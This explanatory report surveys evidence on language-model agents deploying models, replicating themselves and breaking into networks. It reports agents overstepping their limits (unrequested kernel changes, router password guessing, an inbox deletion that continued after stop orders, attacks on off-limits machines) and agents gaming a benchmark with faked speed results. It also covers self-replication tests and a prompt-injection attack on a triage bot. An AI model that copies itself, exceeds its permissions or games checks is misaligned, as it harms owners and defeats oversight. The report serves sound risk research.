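# Using language models to deploy other models and to find and exploit network vulnerabilities

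## What deploying a model and attacking a network involve

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now operate computers as well as answer questions. Two of the tasks they can do this way matter for security. Deployment means setting up another language model to run on a server. Intrusion means searching a network for weaknesses and breaking in through them. Models already complete both tasks in some settings. A model that did one after the other, on machines it had found itself, could copy itself from machine to machine without human direction, as a computer worm does. How close the documented cases come to this depends on which steps the software took and which a person took for it.

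### Model, harness and agent

A model by itself takes in text and produces text; it cannot run a command. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line, that works towards a goal over many steps. The harness is the software that connects the model to the tools. It gives the model its instructions and memory and runs the commands the model writes. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes the central cycle of a harness. The software gives the model the current state of the job, checks the reply for a tool request, runs the tool, returns the result to the model and repeats the cycle until the job counts as finished. A model can take in only so much text at once, so in a long job the harness also has to select which text to keep giving it.

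In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent's success depends on both its model and its harness. They cite SWE-agent, a coding agent whose developers substantially raised its score on a programming test by redesigning the commands it could use, without changing the model. A harness can contain much of its developer's expertise, in which case the agent's success is partly due to the developer.

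### Deployment

The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access to the models over the internet. An open-weight model, such as the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, is one whose weights anyone can download and run on their own hardware. An agent that runs on Claude can't copy Claude because it doesn't have the weights, but it can install Qwen.

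Deployment begins with a machine that has suitable graphics processors, the chips that do the model's arithmetic. The usual obstacle is that they have too little memory. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher and writer, gives the rule of thumb that the memory needed is the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. At the common precision of two bytes, a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 GB. Quantization stores each number less precisely, which reduces the total but usually lowers the model's quality somewhat. indepth.dev's *GPU memory, precision, and multi-GPU inference* does the calculation for models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, and the same calculation gives the other two rows below.

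| Parameters | 2 bytes each | 1 byte each | Half a byte each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 7 GB | 3.5 GB |
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| 122 billion | 244 GB | 122 GB | 61 GB |

A large data-centre card has 80 GB of memory. The 27-billion-parameter model fits on one at two bytes per parameter. The 70-billion-parameter model does not, and at one byte per parameter it leaves only 10 GB free. That may be too little, because a running model also needs working memory, which grows with the length of the text it is processing, and an agent's text gets long. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran a Qwen model of 122 billion parameters on two 80 GB cards. Its files came to about 119 GB, or roughly one byte per parameter. By their figures, renting two such cards costs $5 to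 $8 an hour, so an honest user can get the hardware with little trouble. It is harder for an intruder who wants to run the model on someone else's machine, because few servers that face the internet have processors of this kind.

The weights then have to be copied to the machine. At one gigabit per second, 119 GB takes about 16 minutes. At 100 megabits per second it takes more than two and a half hours, long enough for a connection to drop or a time limit to expire.

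The next step is to set up the inference server, a program that loads the weights and answers requests. Problems at this step tend to come from incompatible software versions. According to its installation guide, vLLM, a widely used inference server, contains parts compiled for one version of CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its processors, and one version of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Other versions may not work, and even the same version of PyTorch can fail if it was built with different settings. The guide therefore recommends a fresh software environment. It also warns that on machines with AMD processors, the wrong version of Python causes the installer to download the Nvidia build without notice, and that build then fails with an error about a missing file. The error message doesn't identify the cause. A human administrator would look up the error, change a version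 and try again, perhaps several times.

The last step is to start the server and check that it answers. In the tests by Air and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 started the server in 26 runs, but the installed model responded in only 6 of them.

### Intrusion

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses, and it has much the same stages as a criminal attack. The 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* from NIST, the US standards institute, still describes these stages adequately.

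The tester first looks for reachable machines, usually by sending network traffic and noting which machines reply. This seldom finds every machine, since some are switched off and others are behind firewalls. The tester then identifies the software on each machine. Programs listen for connections on numbered ports, and many send their name and version to anyone who connects.

Once the attacker knows the names and versions of the software, they can search for a vulnerability, which is a flaw or bad setting that lets someone do what the system should forbid. Much of the search consists of looking up known software vulnerabilities in the public CVE catalogue. An n-day is a flaw that is public or patched but still open on some machines, while a zero-day is a flaw that has no patch yet. To use a flaw, the attacker needs an exploit, a working method or program that takes advantage of it. Sometimes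 no exploit is necessary, for example when an administrator has left a password in a readable file.

If the attempt works, the attacker has a foothold, meaning initial access that lets them run commands on someone else's machine. NIST cautions that many exploits do not give maximum access. In privilege escalation, the attacker goes from limited access to full control of the machine, which often requires a second flaw. In lateral movement, the attacker uses one compromised machine to reach others on the same network, including some that were not visible from outside. The attacker then searches again from each new machine and repeats the stages.

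### Scanners, scripts and agents

Tools for automating this work have existed for decades. A vulnerability scanner compares what it observes on a machine with stored signatures of known flaws and reports the matches. It is fast and has broad coverage, but it reports many flaws that do not exist. It also judges each finding separately, so it can rate three weaknesses as minor when together they would give an attacker access to the whole network. Scanners for web applications also send hostile input to see how the application reacts. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) reports that these scanners raise many false alarms too, as do language models working alone.

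A fixed script carries out actions in an order its author set in advance. If a command returns something unexpected, the script stops or continues regardless. An agent reads the result and uses it to choose the next command. Guo and colleagues use this property to distinguish agents from fixed automation. When an installation fails, the agent can read the error and try another version. When a login page rejects one approach, the wording of the rejection may suggest a different one.

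Happe and Cito (2025), in *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing*, explain why language models may suit network attacks in particular. Penetration testers spend much of their day recognising familiar mistakes in new settings, and corporate networks closely resemble one another. Conditions also change during the attack, since a failed attempt may lock an account or crash a server. An older tool needs hand-written rules to discard what it had recorded about that account, whereas a language model can often adjust to the new message without them. Happe has worked as a professional tester, and he and Cito present much of this as informed speculation. They are firmer about the drawback, which is that the same agent, run repeatedly against the same test network, finds different ways in and sometimes misses what it found before. A script is tedious to write, but it does the same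 thing every time and costs almost nothing to run.

### Why likely steps make an unlikely chain

Unreliability matters more in a long job than in a short one. Suppose that deployment and intrusion take six steps each, and that an agent completes any given step 90% of the time. Its chance of completing all twelve is 0.9^12, or about 28%. At 80% per step, the chance falls to 7%. At 99%, it rises to 89%, so an improvement that would look small on a test of single steps can make an agent much more likely to finish the whole job.

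The success rates measured by Air and colleagues show the same effect. Excluding refusals, their 122-billion-parameter Qwen model attempted the task in 47 runs. Eight of the nine steps succeeded at least three times in four, and the weakest succeeded half the time. Nine of the 47 runs, or 19%, reached the end.

Retrying makes a long chain of steps much more likely to succeed. If each step works 70% of the time, twelve steps in a row succeed about 1% of the time. If the agent gets a second, independent try at every step, the success rate rises to 91% for each step and 32% for the whole chain. Real second tries are rarely independent, since an agent that has misread the situation will often misread it again. A crashed server allows no second try. Even so, retrying is a large part of what the loop contributes.

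An attacker can also try the same method on many targets. If the method works on one machine in a hundred, and each attempt's outcome is independent of the others, the attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts. A low success rate therefore offers little protection when there are many targets and each attempt takes few resources.

### Finding, proving, breaking in, and doing it alone

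Reports of AI hacking tend not to distinguish between finding a flaw, proving that an attacker could exploit it, compromising a real target, and doing any of these without human help.

Anthropic's work on the Firefox browser in early 2026 shows that a model can be much better at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit*, report that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Anthropic then gave the model flaws it had already reported to Mozilla, the browser's maker, and asked for exploits that could read and write a file on the target machine. Several hundred runs, costing about $4,000, produced an exploit in two cases. Neither would have worked against an ordinary user's browser, because Anthropic had removed some protections from the test copy, including the sandbox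 that contains the damage from such flaws.

Models have since improved. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of the published evidence on language models in vulnerability research, concludes that agents, including those using open-weight models, can now find flaws in real software and prove them without human intervention. The review treats a working exploit as confirmation that a flaw is real, and doesn't cover what an attacker does with it afterwards. A real target has its own mix of software versions and settings, and its owner may notice the attack. An attacker can also break in without discovering anything, by exploiting a known flaw that nobody has patched. An agent may therefore have found zero-days without ever entering a company's network, or entered dozens of networks without finding a new flaw.

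Independence from people is a separate matter, and it comes in degrees. Lbath and colleagues measure it in vulnerability research with a scale borrowed from the levels of driving automation, which defines each level by what remains for a person to do. At A3, a person still prepares each target or steps in when the agent gets stuck. At A4, the agent completes the task on a given target with no intervention, and at A5 it also chooses its own targets and works through many of them over long periods. Having a person only check the results afterwards does not lower the level. The scale can also be applied to intrusion, where "autonomous" is similarly loose because it can describe an agent at either A4 or A5.

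Four questions bring these differences out in any particular case:

1. Who chose the target?
2. Who planted the weakness, or knew of it beforehand?
3. Was anyone defending?
4. What did a person do?

In the experiment by Air and colleagues, the researchers built a target with a single easy flaw and named the target in the agent's instructions. It had no web application firewall and no intrusion detection. People wrote the instructions and supplied machines with the right processors, and the agent did the rest of each run by itself.

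On the first question, the agent may choose a different target from the one its operator intended. Happe and Cito describe a laboratory test in which some models attacked machines that their instructions had expressly put off limits. On the second, Lbath and colleagues count results on planted flaws only as benchmark evidence, however capable the agent. On an ordinary network, where no one has planted a flaw, there may be nothing to find, and the agent must decide when to give up. Defenders matter because a failed attempt may raise an alarm that ends the attack. Without them, the agent loses only time and can retry. The fourth question is the easiest to answer too quickly, because a person who types nothing during the attack may still have written the harness, handed over a password or picked the one good run out of twenty.

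## Agents that set up and run other models

An agent that deploys a model on its owner's machine has permission to do so, and nobody is trying to stop it. Researchers can set the same task hundreds of times and check whether the server works, so the evidence on deployment is better than most of the evidence on intrusion. In 2023 agents could complete only parts of a deployment. By late 2026 they were speeding up the software that runs some of the largest open-weight models, although they still sometimes delivered a broken server.

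### Tests from 2023 to 2025

ARC Evals, now METR, wanted to know how close agents were to surviving on their own online. Such an agent would have to earn money, buy computing power, install its own weights and harness on new machines, and try another approach when one failed. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Kinniment, Sato and colleagues tested four agents, three running on GPT-4 and one on Claude, on twelve tasks they thought easier than surviving independently. One task was to set up GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters, on a server rented from Amazon. The agent received an Amazon account, but it had to configure the server, install the software, write some simple code and confirm that the model produced text.

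The agents completed only the easiest of the twelve tasks. They often made plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, then failed to recover when something went wrong. In a task about keeping its own harness running, the Claude agent guessed the harness's location incorrectly and ran a command that would have shut the harness down had it been on that machine. The agents also had trouble opening accounts with online services, so for most tasks the researchers supplied the accounts to test the other steps.

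Two years later the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a more systematic set of tests, *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), which divides self-replication into 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks cover obtaining resources, copying model weights from where they are stored, installing an agent on a new machine and keeping it running there. The five models tested could rent machines from cloud companies and take weights from lightly protected storage, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up an agent that would last. The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 families on the hardest versions of the tasks. This measure is generous, because a model that succeeds only 7% of the time will meet it if attempts are independent. When AISI ran the tests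 on newer models in the third quarter of 2025, the models did best at obtaining money and computing power and were still weak at installing the copy and keeping it running.

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) reported a much stronger result in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They connected 32 models to a harness and told each resulting agent to copy itself into a new container, a closed-off part of a computer that behaves like a separate machine. The agent had to log in, move its files across, install the software, and start the inference server and the copied harness. The researchers deliberately left some packages off the list of required software, so the agent also had to notice what was missing. A trial counted as a success if the server and harness were both running in the new container and the copy replied to a greeting.

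Eleven of the 32 agents succeeded in at least one of ten trials. The best two, which ran on a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 32 billion, each succeeded in seven. An agent running on a Qwen model with only 14 billion parameters succeeded in three. More than eleven of the agents may be able to succeed, since an agent with a 10% chance of success in each trial would fail all ten about 35% of the time.

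However, the achievement is narrower than the title suggests. The weights and launch scripts were already in the agent's folder. Its instructions contained the login credential, and the new container was on the same physical server, with a suitable graphics card reserved for it. The agents didn't have to find a machine, pay for one or break into one. Pan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached more reassuring conclusions because their tests didn't bring out what the models could do. That may be part of the explanation, but the prepared setup also made copying much easier.

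### A working server in two hours

*InferenceBench* (Yeon, Rank and Andriushchenko, 2026) is a harder test of deployment that leaves out the launch scripts. Each agent had two hours and full control of a machine with one 80 GB H100 card, an internet connection, the graphics drivers and the weights of a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, but no server code. By the end, the agent had to have an inference server running that answered requests in OpenAI's standard format and was as fast as the agent could make it.

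The researchers tested 15 configurations, each a model with a harness and sometimes a particular reasoning setting. The models included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight GLM-5. The task had four versions. In three of them, the agent had a single aim: to shorten the wait before the first word of a reply to a long prompt, to speed up long replies, or to serve up to 64 requests at once. The fourth combined all three aims. Each configuration attempted each version three times, for a total of 180 runs.

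Even a fast server had to pass two checks to receive a score. The quality check required the served model to keep at least 95% of its original accuracy on 500 multiple-choice questions, because an agent can gain speed by damaging the model. For the integrity check, a separate AI judge inspected the run for cheating, such as swapping in a different model or sending requests to an outside service.

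| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both checks | 117 | 65.0% |
| Accuracy too low, or quality test not completed | 34 | 18.9% |
| Server unreachable or failing at the end | 18 | 10.0% |
| Cheating | 11 | 6.1% |

Agents got a model running in more than 65% of runs but fewer than 90%. Only 18 runs ended without a server that the researchers could reach, but some of the servers they could reach were unable to finish the quality test.

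The cheating shows the risk of relying on an agent's own account of its work. One server reported generating 118 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per second, which is physically impossible on one card. In two other runs, the server sent a single blank character before it began processing the prompt, so the clock recorded an almost instant first response. The real answer came later and was often good enough to pass the quality check.

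The researchers measured speed against a plain server written with the PyTorch library. The best agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 8.08 times that speed, with failed runs counted as no improvement. The inference server vLLM reached 4.05 times with its default settings. A simple parameter search, which tries one combination of vLLM settings after another and uses the scores to choose the next, reached 11.53 times in the same two hours without a language model. The search's task was easier in one respect because people had already chosen the software and listed the settings to vary. On the test with many simultaneous requests, every agent's average was below the result for vLLM's default settings.

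The agents knew the relevant techniques (quantization came up in 96% of the transcripts, for example) but seldom tested them. The final server ran on vLLM in 169 of the 180 runs, and in the median run the agent tried only one set of settings other than the defaults. Agents usually restarted their servers with the same settings, to recover from a crash.

### Why a good server became a broken one

Some agents measured good performance from their server during the run but delivered a broken one at the end. Yeon and colleagues scored whatever was running when the time expired. They had told the agents to keep improving the server until then, and the software prompted any agent that stopped early to continue. Agents with a working server therefore kept changing it, and each change could break it.

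In one such run, Claude Opus 4.6 started a server with quantization and later relaunched it with an extra setting, without a full measurement in between. It then removed the quantization and changed the format of the server's working memory in the same step. The next launch crashed, and the researchers found no usable server at the end of the run. Because the agent had made two changes at once, it could not tell which one had caused the crash. Other runs failed because newly installed packages conflicted, or because the final start script differed from the one the agent had measured. A human engineer would normally keep the last working version and go back to it after a failed experiment. Yeon and colleagues found no clear case of the agent doing this in the 63 unsuccessful runs.

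Scoring each run by the best valid server it produced at any point raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 3.89 to 7.77 times the baseline speed, and GPT-5.5 from 4.22 to 6.81. GLM-5's score hardly changed because it had mostly kept the best server it built. Claude Opus 4.5 did no better with more time. It averaged 3.37 times the baseline speed with two hours and 3.24 with eight, partly because more of the longer runs ended in a failed or invalid server.

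When the researchers told agents to change one thing at a time, record each result and save the last 15 minutes for checking, Claude Opus 4.7 passed both checks in 11 of 12 runs, up from 5. It also passed 11 of 12 when it started from a working server. These equal results suggest that the model could build a server well enough but had trouble keeping it working, although twelve runs per condition are too few to be certain.

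Someone who only wants the model to answer can avoid much of this difficulty by telling the agent to stop at the first server that works. The successes were mostly simple deployments, since 105 of the 117 successful runs had tried at most one set of non-default settings. Cost is not much of an obstacle either. Two hours on the card cost about $4, and the fees for the agent's own model ranged from about $2 to $133 per run.

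Unfamiliar equipment is a more lasting difficulty. GPT-5.4 passed in 10 of 12 runs in the standard set-up, but in only 7 of 12 on an older A100 card. With a DeepSeek model in place of the Mistral one, it passed in 5. Agents that repeat a familiar procedure will do worse where it doesn't fit, and an agent that has broken into a server can't choose the server's hardware.

### Larger systems and heavier use

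The models in InferenceBench were one or two generations old by the end of 2026. *RSIBench-Infra* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested newer ones on much larger systems. In 16 of its 20 tasks, the agent had to speed up a running model, and in the other 4 it had to speed up training. The largest task used 32 accelerators, the specialised processors that run models, to serve Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Agents had eight hours per task. The researchers then applied each agent's changes to a clean copy of the system and measured the result, so a server that worked only on the agent's own machine received no credit.

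Seven configurations produced 130 scored results, and 86 of them (66.2%) were more than 10% faster than the official recipe, the set-up based on the software makers' own instructions. GPT-6 Astra beat the recipe by that margin on 16 of the 20 tasks and took an average of 3 hours 36 minutes. Claude Opus 5.5 did so on 8 of its 10 scored tasks; the other ten ended in errors from Anthropic's safety policy and were not scored. Some gains came from deep changes, such as a new low-level routine that GPT-6 Astra wrote for one large model, which made the model 1.8 times as fast.

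Only nine of the 130 results scored zero. Four were failed deployments, four had no passing quality check and one broke the rules of the task. In InferenceBench, 35% of runs failed, but much of the difference may come from the starting point. Wu and colleagues gave every agent an official recipe that already ran, and on the serving tasks they also gave it written guidance on how to find and test improvements. Their results show that agents can modify a very large deployment and usually leave it working. They are weak evidence of whether agents can build one from nothing, and with one run per task they can't show how often the same agent would succeed again.

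*ServerBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also published in November, addresses that question more directly. Agents started with a minimal server that handled one request at a time and had eight hours, without internet access, to turn it into a complete system. The test requests came from recorded sessions of coding agents, in which prompts grow over many turns and helpers work in parallel. The score was the market value of the replies delivered on time, divided by the cost of the graphics cards. Of 33 combinations of agent and task, 22 produced a system that passed all the checks, and 13 of those systems beat the best standard server. On one task, the server built by Claude Sonnet 5.5 delivered 4.87 times the value of vLLM. Two models, GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, did not produce a passing system on any of the three tasks.

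The most useful findings concern servers that seemed to work but had faults. Qwen3.8-Max changed its server's rules for accepting requests, then tested it with a short prompt and a session that completed 11 requests. In the final evaluation, the server stalled on a very long prompt because the new rules kept prompts of certain lengths from ever starting. Kimi K3's server stored text it had already processed for reuse, but crashed when it stored the same passage a second time. Claude Opus 5.5 avoided a similar failure by shrinking its server's memory as a stress test. The test showed that the server could read memory it had never filled, and the agent fixed the fault.

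These faults bear on the earlier tests of self-replication, in which Pan and colleagues counted a copy as working once it replied to a greeting. A copied agent would send its own server long and repetitive prompts for hours, the kind of use that exposed the faults, so a copy that passes the greeting test may fail soon after it starts work. However, Zhong and colleagues aimed for high performance, and a plain vLLM installation would avoid faults that come from an agent's own redesign.

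### What people still supplied

Accounts of agents deploying models outside the laboratory are scarce. *Claude Code Off the Laptop*, an undated blog post, gives the clearest one, though the project was small. Its author used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to turn an old gaming computer into a home server. The author switched on remote login under Windows and gave the agent the machine's address. Claude Code worked out the disk layout and made room for Linux. It couldn't stay connected while the computer started from a USB stick, so the author changed the start-up settings and went through the Linux installer by hand, following the agent's directions. Claude Code then configured the networking, security and containers. The author estimates that the whole job took less than 20 minutes.

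The server now runs Ollama, a program for running open-weight models at home, and handles models with 7 billion parameters on a GTX 1070 graphics card. The post doesn't describe how Ollama was installed, so it is better evidence that an agent can prepare a machine than that an agent can complete a difficult model installation. The server had been running for weeks when the author wrote the post, but at one point it filled its disk with old container files and the author had to reset it by hand.

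Larger models take people longer to set up. In *Optimising a 2× GH200 system for Claude Code*, another blogger describes fitting a model with about 140 GB of weights onto two 96 GB cards. Adjusting vLLM took about five hours over a week, including an hour spent on common advice about splitting a model between cards that turned out to be wrong for this machine. The blogger doesn't say that an agent did the work, but it is the same kind of trial and error that agents did in the benchmarks.

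In all the cases where an agent did the work, people had dealt with the parts that involve money, identity or physical objects.

| Case | What people supplied | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Kinniment and colleagues, GPT-J task | An Amazon account with the necessary permissions | Had to configure a server, install the model and test it |
| Pan and colleagues | Weights, launch scripts, login credential, container with a graphics card | Moved the files, found missing packages, started the copy |
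| Yeon and colleagues | An H100, drivers, weights, full control of the machine | Chose, installed and tuned the server software |
| Wu and colleagues | Up to 32 accelerators, weights, a running server or training job | Changed the software and packaged the result |
| Zhong and colleagues | Graphics cards, weights, a minimal server, measuring tools | Designed and tested a complete server |
| *Claude Code Off the Laptop* | The computer, remote login, the steps at the keyboard | Prepared the disk and configured the system |

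An honest user can get most of this easily. At Harvard, for example, the Kempner Institute's *HPC Agentic Recipes* gives researchers tested launch scripts for open-weight models, and each user may use up to 16 graphics cards at once on the main partitions. An agent acting without human help would have to earn the same things, or get them by deception or theft. Of these tests, only RepliBench measured much of that, and the models it tested struggled with identity checks, among other things.

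### Servers left open

NVIDIA's *Set Up vLLM* notes that a local vLLM server does not require authentication by default. This does little harm while only programs on the same machine can reach the server. If it also accepts connections from the internet, strangers can run their own requests at the owner's expense, and criminals have made a business of doing this.

InferenceBench showed that agents strongly tend to choose vLLM, and if an agent accepts vLLM's defaults, only the surrounding network protects the server. None of the three server benchmarks checked whether the server rejected unauthorised users, and adding a password would not have helped an agent told to maximise speed. Whether a server is protected depends partly on what the owner asks for. On the home server, where Claude Code was asked to configure security, remote login requires a key and a second proof of identity, and outside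 connections go through a private network.

People make the same mistake without an agent's help. The blog post *using a large open coding model without a gpu* (2026) describes serving a large model on rented cards by following a cloud company's tutorial almost unchanged, which produced a server with no authentication. The author knew this and told readers to keep the address secret and shut the server down when they weren't using it. A secret address is weak protection because anyone who learns it can use the server.

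An exposed agent is more dangerous than an exposed model because it has access to other accounts and data. Krebs on Security (2026) reported in March on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own computers and connect to their email, files and chat accounts. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional penetration tester, found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet after what O'Reilly called a cursory search. Through a badly configured page, an outsider could read every credential the agent used and months of private messages, send messages in the owner's name, and alter what the agent showed its owner. The report attributes the exposed pages to users, and there is no sign that agents set them up.

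In another case from the same report, a language model did play a part in installing an agent that nobody had asked for. The makers of Cline, a coding assistant, used a Claude session to sort incoming problem reports automatically. In January 2026 an attacker submitted a problem report whose title contained a hidden instruction to install a package. This is prompt injection, in which a model follows a command in text it should treat as information. The attacker then used several further weaknesses to get a malicious package into an official Cline update. The update installed OpenClaw, a second agent, on thousands of systems and gave it full access to the machine.

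## Individuals who turned an agent on their own networks

Anyone may install a model on their own server, but attacking a network without its owner's permission is a crime in most countries. People who want to see what an agent can do as an intruder therefore tend to start with their own networks. Several have published accounts that include details formal tests leave out, such as what the agent did while its owner was out of the room. But these writers also chose the target, gave the agent its access and decided what to report.

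### A journalist's home network

In September 2026 Will Knight, who writes an AI newsletter for WIRED, described letting an agent probe his home network over several days. The agent ran on a version of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, in a ready-made harness for security work. When Knight asked it to look at the network, it listed about a dozen devices within moments and named several weaknesses. The printer let anyone on the network log in, which could expose documents waiting to print. The stereo revealed the last song it had played and let anyone change the music. Some smart-home devices had outdated firmware (built-in software).

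A vulnerability scanner would probably have found much of this, but the agent also explained the risks. It sensibly advised Knight to secure the printer, update the firmware and move the smart-home devices to a guest network, where a compromised speaker could not reach the PCs. The agent also found dozens of faults, including unprotected credentials, in a folder of web projects that Knight had written with AI help.

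A Linux machine on the network was a harder target. The agent scanned it and judged it relatively secure, and Knight asked whether it could find a way to log in. It deduced a valid username from the names of other systems and tried some obvious passwords, which failed. When it offered to write a program that would guess passwords in bulk, Knight told it not to. The agent then found a cryptographic key, a file that can be used instead of a password, on Knight's own computer and logged in with it. It began looking for the password that would give it full control, but Knight doesn't report that it found one.

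| Target | What the agent found | What it did | Access it already had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printer | Open to anyone on the network | Reported it | Home network |
| Stereo | Open controls, leaked information | Read the last song played | Home network |
| Smart-home devices | Outdated firmware | Reported it | Home network |
| Web projects | Dozens of faults | Reported them | The project files |
| Linux machine | A key that opened it | Logged in, looked for a password | Home network, Knight's computer |
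| Router | A login page | Tried common passwords | Home network |

The login to the Linux machine is the only break-in in the table, and it depended on a key the agent could already access. An outsider would first have had to get into Knight's computer. Starting with access to that computer, the agent managed lateral movement and began privilege escalation. This result is useful because real intruders also look for keys left on compromised machines, but the experiment did not test whether the agent could have entered the house's network from the internet.

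### Agents that went further than asked

The table includes the router because the agent did something Knight had not requested. A few hours after the Linux login, Knight asked the agent whether it could see any new machines. It found the router and tried several common username and password combinations. Knight noted that doing the same on somebody else's network could have caused serious trouble. It is less clear whether the agent went against Knight's order to stand down. Knight may have meant only that it should stop guessing passwords, and the agent acted as if that were so.

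The lack of refusals may have made this behaviour more likely, but an ordinary model had overstepped in a similar way in 2024. Buck Shlegeris, head of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was using a simple harness that let Claude run commands and see the results. Shlegeris asked the agent to connect to a desktop computer on the network, gave it the username, walked away and forgot about it.

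Shlegeris came back ten minutes later and found that the agent had located the desktop, logged in and kept going. It had looked over the system and begun upgrading software, including the kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent investigated why the upgrade was slow and, when the machine still didn't have the new kernel, edited the settings that control how the computer starts. Shlegeris let it continue because he was amused, and the computer stopped booting.

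The agent had permission to log in, so it did not break into anything. Its mistake was to carry on after it had finished the job. Neowin's *Rogue AI goes Admin-mode* says that Shlegeris had asked for software updates and changes to security settings, but the post it reproduces shows that he asked the agent only to connect. Neowin therefore describes an agent that went too far with an assigned job, when by Shlegeris's account the agent took on that job without being asked.

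Telling an agent to ask first doesn't reliably prevent this. Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had told an OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting. In February 2026, according to Krebs on Security, it began deleting the messages in Yue's inbox anyway. It ignored the orders to stop that Yue sent from a phone, and Yue had to run to the computer to halt it.

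Other agents have waited for approval. Melablog's *Ho chiesto all'Ai di configurare il Router* recounts how the writer Iván Linares had two agents check a home router. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found that a quick-connect feature with known weaknesses was still on. It explained the changes it wanted to make and waited for Linares to agree before applying them and restarting the router. Before letting an OpenClaw agent attack one of its older networks, the security company Sophos wrote procedures for the agent that included an approval step. When the agent could not get past a scrambled password, it proposed renting a machine with a graphics processor to crack it, which gave its operators a chance to refuse. SecuritySenses' *We Gave OpenClaw Red Team Tools (It Found Domain Admin)* (2026) notes that nobody had suggested the rental.

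An agent can also end up accessing other people's systems when its owner's request doesn't mention security. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes a request to book a sold-out fitness class that ended in what it calls Australia's first known autonomous AI hack. Android Authority's *How one guy accidentally hacked all a company's robot vacuums* (2026) describes a man who gained access to a manufacturer's whole fleet while using Claude Code to help him steer his own vacuum with a game controller. The agent did roughly what he wanted, and the manufacturer's weak access checks let him reach the other vacuums.

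### A supply chain "owned" in 12 minutes

Denny Sentinel's May 2026 post *I let an AI agent loose on my network* claims that an agent running on DeepSeek-V4 took over an entire software supply chain in under 12 minutes. A software supply chain is the systems a company uses to write, build and distribute its programs. This one had a server that builds code, a server that provides the packages the code depends on, a store for finished programs and a developer's workstation. According to the post, the agent needed only one backup file, left readable on a web server, to compromise all four.

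The author's description of the set-up undermines the claim. The agent had full control of the hypervisor, the software that ran all 16 containers on the two networks, so it could start, stop and alter them without breaking into any of them. The author had planted the weaknesses on the web server, including the backup file. The four supply-chain containers were bare Ubuntu installations, switched off and with no services to attack, and the author told the agent to "create your own victim".

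In the first minute or so, the agent scanned the web server and found the planted file, which held a database password and an address on the second network. There was no database at that address. The agent then used its control of the hypervisor to list the supply-chain containers and start them.

On the build server, the agent installed a small database and a web page and filled them with simulated build records, including three made-up keys for releasing software to customers. It then read the keys back from the page, which required no password. There was no production system for the keys to open, though the post concludes that the agent "had production access". On the next machine, the agent set up a package server that accepted uploads from anyone, and uploaded a malicious package to it. On the third, it created a store for finished programs, also with no check on uploads.

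The post compares these steps with the real attacks on CircleCI, Codecov and SolarWinds. The attackers in those cases had to get into systems that other people had built and were using, whereas the agent here created each weakness moments before exploiting it. The post also says its author had thought the network was properly segmented, but no firewall rule separated its two halves.

The agent quickly found a planted file and then set up several small services in a few minutes. Setting up services is closer to deployment than to intrusion. Building and compromising the mock supply chain took twelve minutes, but a real one might take far longer to compromise or might withstand the attack.

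The author disclosed all of this, so the post is misleading but not dishonest. Its title and opening describe the story the agent acted out, and the facts that make it less impressive come later, among the technical details. Readers of any such report should therefore check the set-up first, above all what access the agent had at the start and whether the thing it compromised already existed then.

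### The right weakness and a failed proof

Ready-made practice networks avoid part of this problem because someone other than the agent built the targets. *Experimenting with Claude Code CLI in the Home Lab* (jessefmoore, 2026) describes giving Claude Code a machine with attack tools on the LeHack 2024 practice network. The agent produced "pretty neat reports" but needed a lot of guidance and correction. It did much better once the author had organised its folders and added existing scripts, because it no longer had to write new tools for familiar tasks. The author's experience therefore contributed to the result through both the corrections and the scripts.

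A neat report can still contain a finding that fails when tested. YesWeHack, a company that runs programmes paying outsiders to report security flaws, gives an example in *Hacking in the age of AI* (2026). Its testers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 check the search box of a deliberately vulnerable shopping site. The model reported cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser, and supplied a link to demonstrate it. The link didn't work because the site blocked the type of input the model had used.

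But the flaw was real. A person read the code the model had pointed to, worked out what the site was blocking, and wrote a different proof that worked. Someone who trusted the model would have submitted a proof that failed, while someone who only tried the link might have decided that the site was safe.

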